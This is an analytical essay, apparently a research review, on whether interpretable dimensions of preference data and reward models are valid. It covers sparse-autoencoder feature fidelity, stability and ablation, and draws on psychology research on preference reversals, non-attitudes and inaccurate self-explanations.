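A case study tests an explanation when the researcher chooses the pairs without knowing whether they will support it. She can draw them at random from the feature's whole range and predict which answer won in each pair before looking. More pairs make the test stricter. An explanation that fails for half of all pairs has a one in eight chance of fitting three random ones. With 30 random pairs, an explanation that fails for a tenth of all pairs has a 4% chance of fitting every one.

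Before reading, she should also write down rival explanations and the cases where they predict different choices. The table shows these for the sustainability effect. Each cell gives one explanation's prediction for an answer with the property in the column heading.

| Explanation | Emphasizes sustainability when the user asks how to cut household emissions | Gives full practical help and adds an irrelevant sentence on sustainability | Dwells on tradition instead of giving practical help |
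|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators dislike irrelevant themes | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Annotators miss the practical help that the theme replaces | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Annotators dislike environmentalism | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |

These explanations all predict that the answer about sustainability will lose in the three printed pairs, so those pairs can't be used to tell them apart. A researcher could use pairs like those in the table instead, either by finding them in the dataset or by writing them and asking new annotators to choose. Writing new pairs would be an intervention on the answers themselves.

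Riggs used a similar approach on the reward model, comparing examples that should activate a feature with counterexamples that should not. To test two features for repeated text, he measured the effect of removing them across five questions and four paraphrases of each answer. Removal had the largest effect on exact repetitions, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated answers. Of about 155,000 pairs, he had examined only the 2,000 with the largest score differences, so he may have missed features that matter in more typical pairs.

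Some of his labels for the features failed when he tested them. A few features that seemed to respond to famous people and movies affected the scores, but he couldn't change the scores by writing prompts that named such people or movies. He now suspects that these features respond to items in a list.

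## Does a readable explanation show that a dimension is correct?

Riggs's labels about famous people and movies were easy to read and probably wrong. Suppose a researcher names a feature "admits uncertainty". The name might fit only the pairs with the largest feature values, while the other pairs contain evasive answers. The feature might stay inactive for many answers that do admit uncertainty. It might disappear if someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Or the name might be accurate even though the feature has no effect on the reward model's score. Fidelity, the usual check on a description, can reveal only the first of these problems.

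### How much a passing description explains

A description can pass the fidelity test of Movva and colleagues even if it explains only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. For each pair of answers, a language model picks the one that the description fits better, or neither, and the test correlates these choices with the feature's values. If a description were unrelated to its feature, correlations over 300 pairs would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Correcting for 32 tests puts the cutoff about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, at a correlation of 0.18.

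A fidelity score is easier to grasp as a rate of correct guesses. Suppose the judge always picks an answer and is right in a share p of pairs, however large the feature's value. Then

fidelity = c(2p − 1),

where c is the average size of the feature's values divided by their standard deviation. It is 0.80 if the values follow a bell curve around zero and 1 if they all have the same size. A fidelity of 0.18 therefore means that the judge picks the right answer in about 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The average for sparse features, 0.33, corresponds to about 70%.

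The table shows Movva and colleagues' averages over seven datasets. A description counts as distinct if no other passing description means roughly the same thing.

| Source of the 32 dimensions | Average fidelity | Descriptions that pass | Distinct descriptions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding numbers with the most variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
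| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The autoencoder clearly does best, but 40% of the unprocessed embedding numbers in the second row also received a passing description, even though no algorithm had selected them for having a meaning.

Few of the passing descriptions are likely to be flukes. Movva and colleagues keep the best of five candidates, which makes a chance pass more likely, but even if all 32 features were meaningless and the candidates' scores were independent, the probability that at least one feature would pass is only about 12%. More importantly, a description with a real but weak connection to its feature can also pass. The first version of their paper lists all 160 features that passed, from 16 in one dataset to 31 in another, and gives each feature's effect and frequency but not its fidelity, so readers can't tell which descriptions fit well and which barely passed.

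A low fidelity score doesn't show what went wrong, either. Movva and colleagues point out that the score depends on the feature, the description and the judge. A feature with a clear meaning can score badly because GPT-5 described it poorly or because GPT-5-mini applied a good description inconsistently.

Even if every feature's name is accurate, the list can also leave out most of what makes annotators' choices predictable. In HH-RLHF, the sparse features achieved only 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena.

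### Cases that the feature misses

Movva and colleagues calculate fidelity only from pairs in which the feature's value isn't zero, so fidelity can be high even if the feature is inactive for half of the answers that admit uncertainty.

Their autoencoder keeps only about four features per pair, so it can miss smaller differences. Suppose two answers differ greatly in format, tone, length and level of detail, and slightly in how much they discuss sustainability. The sustainability feature may then be zero because the other differences are larger. So a zero doesn't always mean that the answers are alike in that respect.

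Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for missed cases, using features from language models rather than from preference data. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the examples and no description, so a bad description couldn't lower the score. In early trials, including an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general.

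They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. An automated score measured how well a language model could predict each feature's activity from its description. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The test used only ten passages per feature, so a feature that responds to 80% of suitable passages would still respond to five or fewer about 3% of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82 low sensitivities, but it can't explain the 23 lowest.

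To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, people compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83% of those that had activated it.

Most readable features thus did well, but readability only weakly predicted which ones did (the two scores correlated at 0.24). The 6% may also be too low for features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled for being too rare or not responding to shortened versions of their own examples, which they note may have favored simpler features. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew larger.

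Feature absorption is one known cause of missed cases. An autoencoder with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra can save space by activating only the algebra feature when a text is about algebra. The mathematics feature then misses those texts, and its own examples don't show the gap. Preference features could have the same problem. The Chatbot Arena list includes both "refuses user's request" (an effect of −31 points) and "gives a generic one-sentence refusal" (−8 points). If the more specific feature absorbs short refusals, the −31 figure describes only the remaining refusals. Movva and colleagues could check this by having a language model look for refusals in pairs where the "refuses user's request" feature is zero.

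### Finding the same feature twice

If a feature reflects something real in the data, repeated training should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting point. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of data. They paired each feature from a smaller run with at most one feature from a run on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) and checked whether the two pointed in nearly the same direction. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

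The small runs still reconstructed the language model's internal vectors well, and their features were often as easy to describe as those of the large run. In several settings, training on less data gave better interpretability scores. Two autoencoders can therefore seem equally readable even though most of their features differ, so a good description is weak evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

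Two runs can disagree without both being wrong. Ghosh and colleagues cite work that found that unstable features carry little information individually but tend to cluster in small groups of directions that do reappear across runs. This resembles the rotation problem, in which warmth and accuracy can be replaced by two mixtures of them without changing any prediction. Two runs may likewise find the same plane but describe it with different axes.

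Two sets of readable dimensions may divide the same data at different levels of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. A feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger autoencoders contain information that smaller ones lack. A small autoencoder may therefore leave things out, while the features of a large one may be combinations of simpler parts, so neither gives a definitive list of features.

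An autoencoder with 32 features, like Movva and colleagues', may well be more stable than one with 131,000, but their check on repeated runs compared only the features' descriptions.

Even identical descriptions wouldn't show that two features are the same. If each feature correlates with the judge's labels at 0.33 and the features share nothing except what the description captures, they would correlate with each other at only 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11. A more direct check would be to run both autoencoders on the same pairs of answers and correlate the features' values.

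### Comparisons with simpler methods

A readable feature is good evidence of meaning only if a method that shouldn't find anything meaningful produces less readable ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on interpretability as features from trained models. This may be partly because text has its own patterns. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it.

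Random reward heads pose the same problem for accuracy, as the tests on Gemma-2B-RM showed. To test names in the same way, researchers could train one autoencoder on a reward model and another on the same network before preference training. If the name "ethical considerations" appeared in both with equally good scores, it would not be evidence that preference training had created a concern for ethics.

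*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse features help with a practical task, classification. The researchers collected 113 classification problems, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and trained probes on the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used sparse features, while others applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the raw activations. For each problem, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They did this both with and without the sparse-feature probes among the options and compared the results.

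Probes on sparse features were selected for 14 of the 113 problems, but including them as candidates slightly lowered average performance. The researchers had expected sparse features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, because each feature was supposed to correspond to a concept. They found no average benefit under any of these conditions. On eight problems where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression.

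These problems all had labels, so the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Sparse features could still help find concepts that nobody had thought to label. But the results are evidence against the assumption that the features are the language model's own concepts, since a probe built from those concepts should have had an advantage in at least some cases.

### Do readable features work better?

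Developers can use a feature to steer a language model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. They hope that a "cake" feature, for example, will make the text mention cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and measured whether the more readable ones were also better for steering. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an incoherent text scored zero even if it mentioned cake.

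Readability and steering were weakly related, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. So, ignoring ties, the more readable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared or reversed for those with many active features.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the language model's predictions of the next word. This improved steering by about 53% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, readability and steering were almost uncorrelated. Measuring influence therefore worked better than looking for clear descriptions as a way to find features that influence a model.

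The study compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show that any particular readable feature is useless. It also measures changes in the text a chatbot writes. A reward model outputs a score, so the relevant effect is the change in that score.

### Removing a feature from a reward model

To measure that effect, a researcher can ablate the feature, which means setting its value to zero and recalculating the score. Suppose an autoencoder rewrites a reward model's last-layer embedding φ as

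φ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is its value and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Since the score is w·φ, feature k contributes fₖ(w·dₖ), and removing it takes away exactly that amount. The remainder, w·e, is the part of the score that no feature explains.

The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* computes its score from its features alone. The researchers describe the scores as attributable to "interpretable concepts", but this is true only if the features are named correctly.

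A feature can strongly affect answers' scores but barely affect which answer is chosen. Suppose a feature has w·d = 0.3, with a value of 2.0 for answer A and 1.5 for answer B. Removing it lowers A's score by 0.6 and B's by 0.45, so A's lead shrinks by only 0.15. If A was ahead by 0.3, its predicted chance of being chosen falls from 57% to 54%. Researchers should therefore report the change in the lead as well as the change in the score.

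Steering a reward model means adding to a feature's value instead of removing it. At the last layer this provides no new information, because each added unit changes every answer's score by the same 0.3. At earlier layers the effect can depend on the text, since the rest of the network still processes the altered activations. But a large addition may produce activations that no real answer would cause, and the resulting score is then weak evidence of how the model scores real answers.

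Ablation can also understate a feature's importance. If two features both track refusals, a model that loses one may still be able to use the other. And some features can't be ablated. Movva and colleagues' features come from a general-purpose embedding model, so they aren't part of any reward model.

Most importantly, ablation and steering change a feature's numbers, whatever the feature is called. Ablating the invented "warmth" feature could show that the feature affects the score, but not that warmth affects it.

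### Rewriting the answer

To test whether a dimension is correctly named "warmth", a researcher has to make an answer warmer, try to keep everything else the same, and compare the two versions' scores on that dimension. But the rewording usually changes other things too.

The second rewrite in *RATE* is meant to cancel out those changes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for warmth, and the rewriter fixes typos and smooths the prose whatever its instructions, which adds 0.6 points. If a warm answer scores 2.0, its cold rewrite loses 0.4 and gains 0.6, so it scores 2.2. Comparing the two directly would make warmth appear to lower the score by 0.2. If the rewriter then makes the cold version warm again, the result scores 2.6. The two rewrites differ by 0.4, the true effect of warmth, because both have had the same polishing.

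This works only if the side effects are the same in both versions. If the second rewrite polished the text further and added another 0.1 points, the estimate would be 0.5. The method also can't remove side effects that change with the attribute. If making an answer cold cuts 30 words and making it warm adds them back, the two versions still differ in length, and the estimate includes the effect of those 30 words as well as the effect of warmth.

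A researcher can ask the rewriter to keep the length fixed, and have people rate both versions for warmth, accuracy and detail without seeing the reward model's scores. If only the warmth ratings change, the rewrite has isolated warmth from the other two. Some attributes can't be isolated even in principle. For example, turning a refusal into a helpful answer replaces nearly all of its content.

A successful rewriting test combined with ablation is strong evidence that a feature's name is correct. Suppose that making answers warmer raises both the feature's value and the score, and that the score rises much less once the feature is removed. Then the name describes something that changes the feature, and the feature accounts for much of the effect on the score. If warmth raises the score equally with and without the feature, the model must be detecting warmth in some other way.

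### What moves the score and what moved the annotator

All these experiments test the reward model. They could show that a model penalizes the phrase "I'm not certain", but not whether annotators disliked the phrase itself or only the unhelpful answers that often contained it.

To find out, a researcher has to run the experiment on people. She shows new annotators, in random order, two versions of an answer that differ only in the phrase, and asks which they prefer. Because she controls the difference, she doesn't have to rely on the annotators' explanations. If people prefer the version without the phrase 55% of the time, she needs about 800 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If people show no preference but the reward model scores one version higher, the model has learned a shortcut.

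A dimension can also cause human choices without causing the reward model's score. In a specialized field, for example, people may prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, while the reward model scores both the same because it can't distinguish them. A researcher who looked only for features inside the reward model would never find correctness.

### In defense of naming features afterwards

Supporters of post hoc interpretation can defend it while accepting most of these criticisms. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions "only a starting point" that highlights patterns for further study. On this view, a name is a hypothesis, and its origin doesn't matter as long as someone tests it on new evidence. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that sparse features are valuable for finding concepts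 nobody had specified, though they accept that these features often perform worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance.

The evidence partly supports them. A list drawn up in advance would probably not include the penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment, and Inverse Constitutional AI tended to miss it. A false hypothesis also does little harm if someone tests it before acting on it.

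As a further safeguard, WIMHF has GPT-5 name each feature without showing it which answers people chose, so the preference that the regression later finds can't influence the name. Liu and colleagues lack this safeguard because they first use the choices to select features and then look up the descriptions. With thousands of features to select from, some will have descriptions that suit the task.

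This defense answers the objection that names invented afterwards are worthless. It doesn't show that any particular name is right, and it depends on someone doing the further study. Of the 160 features in the first version of the WIMHF paper, 98 have a statistically significant relationship with people's choices. Movva and colleagues tested the influence of only one of these, the refusal feature, by altering the training data. The other 97 may be good hypotheses, but a developer who changes a chatbot because of their names is treating them as findings.

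## Do people have stable preferences for a dimension to match?

Checking a dimension against people's judgements makes sense only if those people would judge in much the same way again. Researchers rarely know whether they would. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets hardly ever include the same person's answers to a repeated question. Since the 1950s, psychologists have questioned the same people more than once and found that many answers change with the form or wording of the question, or for no obvious reason.

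### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

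Someone who would rather play the safe bet than the long shot should ask a higher price to sell it. Over six pairs, the students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Most of them (127, or 73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

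Carelessness can't explain this. Random mistakes pull any percentage toward 50%, so if mistakes were the only problem, at most 12% of the students' true preferences favored the safe bet. For 51% of their choices to favor it, they would have had to choose almost at random, and their choices would then have been unrelated to their prices. But students priced the safe bet higher 17% of the time when they had chosen it and 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic also used a formal model to reject unreliability as the sole cause. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

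Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). Their choices depended on how much they could lose, which had no such effect on prices.

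An algorithm trained on the prices would therefore learn that people care about the prize, and one trained on the choices would learn that they care about the loss. Each dimension could predict new answers in the format it was learned from. AI datasets also differ in format, since Chatbot Arena records votes between two answers and PRISM records ratings on a 100-point scale. Movva and colleagues found that Arena users like an informal style and PRISM annotators dislike it, but this result compares two ways of asking as well as two groups of people.

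Repeating a question doesn't necessarily expose such a conflict. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave each answer three times. Six of them always reversed their preference after choosing a safe bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic made available a transcript of an interview with one student, who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only one of the two questions would have made his preference look stable.

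The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after learning that someone could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely without playing a bet. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) reports the same pattern of reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

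### Preferences made while answering

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments on preference and concludes that people often put a preference together while answering, rather than recalling one from memory. The result depends on what the question makes salient. In one experiment, people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that a choice calls for a reason, and saving lives is a good one, while filling in a number requires people to trade lives against money.

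Annotators who choose between AI answers may also look for a reason that is easy to defend, such as accuracy or safety. A dimension for safety could then affect their choices more than it would if they had to say how much convenience they would give up for it. This matters most when a researcher wants to call the dimension a value. In another study that Slovic cites, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, so the two formats support different conclusions about what these people value.

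Wording can have a similar effect. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% chose a program that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first program, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although the outcomes were the same. A dimension for certainty would raise an option's predicted win rate in a dataset where outcomes were worded as lives saved and lower it in one where they were worded as deaths.

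People's choices also depend on the other options. In the asymmetric dominance effect, people become more likely to choose A over B when they also see a third option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Community Alignment's annotators saw four answers at a time. If two were warm and one of those was plainly worse than the other, the better one might win partly because of that comparison, but the win would be attributed to a "warmth" dimension. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this effect, because an answer's score in that model doesn't depend on the other answers.

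### Answers without an opinion

Some people answer questions without having a preference. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from random guessing. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on these questions. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

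If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the other 70% flip a coin each time, 65% will give the same answer twice. Even a model that knew every fixed opinion, or a single feature that determined them all, could predict only 65% of the answers. Random answers therefore make every real dimension look weaker, though they don't create false ones.

Converse tested this mixture of fixed opinions and guesses on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In his model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so their second answer shouldn't help to predict their third. The answers fitted this prediction closely, though those to other questions fitted less well.

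However, people with weak but stable leanings would give the same result. If each person leans towards one side and answers accordingly 77% of the time, about 65% would take the same side twice. Those who changed sides would have given one answer of each kind in random order, so their second answer still wouldn't help to predict their third. It matters which account is true, because a model that knew everyone's leaning could predict 77% of the answers under this account, but only 65% under the first. Even a fourth interview would hardly settle the question, because 39% of people would give the same answer all four times under the first account and 35% under the second.

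### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the annotation of AI answers and distinguish four kinds of response. The table illustrates them with cases where a PRISM annotator rated the same exchange more than once.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example and ratings out of 100 | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
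| Constructed preference | The annotator judges by whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63, 85 | Use it for training and allow for differences between people |

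They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. An annotator judges the same item at another time, in different words or in a different order, or judges several items about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. Answers that change with the order suggest that the annotator is taking shortcuts. Conflicting answers about one value suggest that she has no coherent position on it.

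When the same PRISM annotator rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs differed by that much, so it is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM.

They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the question, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts (9%) and one as a genuine preference (2%). These percentages don't apply to annotations in general, because all 44 cases had already failed a consistency test. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, because the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one rating over another.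 There is at least one possible reason for the greeting's different ratings. PRISM shows annotators several chatbots' answers together, so the same polite reply might earn 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones, which would be a context effect rather than the absence of a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effects of wording using *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which US annotators rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request. Because the annotators rated requests, their ratings are only indirect evidence about preferences between answers. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request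 for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Some of these differences cancel out when researchers average over annotators. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor requests, however, averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Inconsistencies like those in the app ratings would hardly affect a dimension learned from pooled ratings, but the dimension could represent the different wording of the reactor requests as a real difference in harm.

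In four other pairs, one of the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other. Annotators rated the more harmful request more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much higher inconsistency rate for *PluriHarms*, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%), but this counts every difference of at least 15 points, in either direction. In about 106 of those cases, the annotator gave the more harmful request the higher rating, which their appendix classifies as consistent.

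### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. Because no *PluriHarms* annotator rated the same request twice, they used a different measure. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected for the same number of her ratings drawn at random.

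A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings of, say, privacy requests are as scattered as a random selection of her ratings. Most annotators averaged less than 1, so their ratings had some structure. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, because that mean lies midway between the two halves. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, describe the full 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

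They also report that filtering changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. To simulate this, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Of the 150 requests in *PluriHarms*, 17 is 11% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine them. Small panels can also change their verdict on borderline requests by chance. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many changes to expect without any difference in consistency.

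A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator's preferences are unstable, either. Suppose one annotator rates every privacy request 90, while another gives 10 to a harmless request and 90 to a serious one. The second has the higher ratio because she distinguishes between them. Filtering out annotators with high ratios would remove considered opinions like hers along with careless ones, and if annotators like her also tend to be more permissive, it would make the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

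### How unreliable answers limit a correlation

Inconsistent raters put a ceiling on how strongly a dimension can correlate with their ratings, and an unreliable dimension lowers that ceiling further. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, combines the two effects:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the dimension × reliability of the judgements)

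Suppose annotators rate the warmth of the same answers twice, two weeks apart, and their ratings correlate at 0.5. The "warmth" dimension is more reliable, and its values from two training runs correlate at 0.9. Even if the dimension perfectly matched what people perceive as warmth, its observed correlation with the ratings would be only √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.89.

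The formula corrects only for random error. If annotators always see the answers in the same order and tend to favor the first one, they will do so on both occasions, and this bias will make the reliability high. The student who priced his safe bet at 400 points three times was also perfectly reliable. The formula also cannot correct for a bias that affects both measures. If exclamation marks raise both people's warmth ratings and the dimension's values, the observed correlation may be too high.

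### Weak preferences and clear ones

Defenders of preference data can reply that an inconsistent annotator may still have a preference. If she picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents by scoring A 1.1 points higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be reasonable. Converse's data are consistent with this reply, since weak preferences can explain the changes of side as well as guessing can.

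Whether the reply succeeds depends on what varies between the contexts. If the annotator picks B when she notices one of its real advantages, many such choices will average out to something close to her overall leaning. But suppose A appears on the left in 75% of the contexts and she always picks the answer on the left. She would then choose A 75% of the time because of its position, not because she prefers it, and collecting more such choices wouldn't help.

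Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. In their analysis, ratings were steadier where the judgement was easy. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of annotators gave ratings within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor requests. Slovic likewise applies the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He notes that economists failed to eliminate preference reversals by raising the stakes, but succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators repeat the task often, but they can't get the same kind of feedback on whether they prefer a warm answer to a brisk one.

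Dimensions that track obvious failures, such as an answer that only repeats the question, probably correspond to stable preferences. There is less reason to expect this of dimensions for tone or political balance. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, so many of the remaining choices probably reflect less stable preferences. Researchers should measure stability separately for each dimension, since a dataset's overall consistency could hide large differences between dimensions.

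### Which questions to ask again

A validation dataset needs repeated questions to estimate reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator at least 15 to 20 earlier items again, preferably in another session and otherwise after at least 20 other items, so that she doesn't just remember her answers. Someone who guesses between two options has a 2% chance of repeating at least 15 of 20 choices, so 20 repeated items can expose most guessers. They are too few to rank the other annotators, because 16 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task costs $250 at 50 cents per annotation.

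For datasets that many people will use, they recommend repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. Items repeated to validate a dimension should cover its whole range, because people may be sure about very warm and very cold answers but guess about those in between. With 300 repeated ratings, an estimated reliability of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.09.

Rewording a question shows whether a judgement depends on the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of the items. Both versions must mean the same thing, so "Is this response accurate?" can't be paired with a question about whether it is accurate and complete. Researchers testing a preference dimension must also decide whether to reword the annotators' instructions or the answers they rate. Rewording the instructions should leave the judgements unchanged. A paraphrased answer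 should get the same rating for accuracy, but its warmth may really have changed, because warmth depends on the wording.

Reordered questions show the same two answers with left and right swapped. If the order is randomized across annotators, a habit of choosing the left answer won't favor one side of the dimension. But measuring how many of an annotator's choices depend on position requires showing that annotator both orders.

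The student with the 400-point bet might have passed all these tests, because his preference changed only when he had to set a price. Annotators should therefore choose between some pairs of answers and also rate each of those answers separately, with other items in between. If a "warmth" dimension predicts which answer people choose but not how highly they rate each answer alone, it matches a preference they have only when comparing answers. Consistency across formats would be stronger evidence of a stable preference, although annotators could still be wrong about their reasons or disagree about what "warm" means.

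## Can people say which dimensions moved them?

An annotator who makes the same choice every time can still be wrong about why she makes it. Researchers often use annotators' reasons to check a dimension, as Movva and colleagues did when they matched features to written explanations. But if people mostly guess at their reasons, a match shows only that the feature sounds like a good reason. Psychologists have tested the reasons people give by changing something about a choice and asking whether it influenced them. They have also used statistics to work out what mattered to a person and compared the result with her own account.

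### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also make the opposite mistake. In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

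Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. People base these judgements on theories that most of those around them share, and their explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be plausible. If this is right, annotators will mention accuracy and clarity whether or not these affected their choice, and will rarely mention that an answer was on the left or longer.

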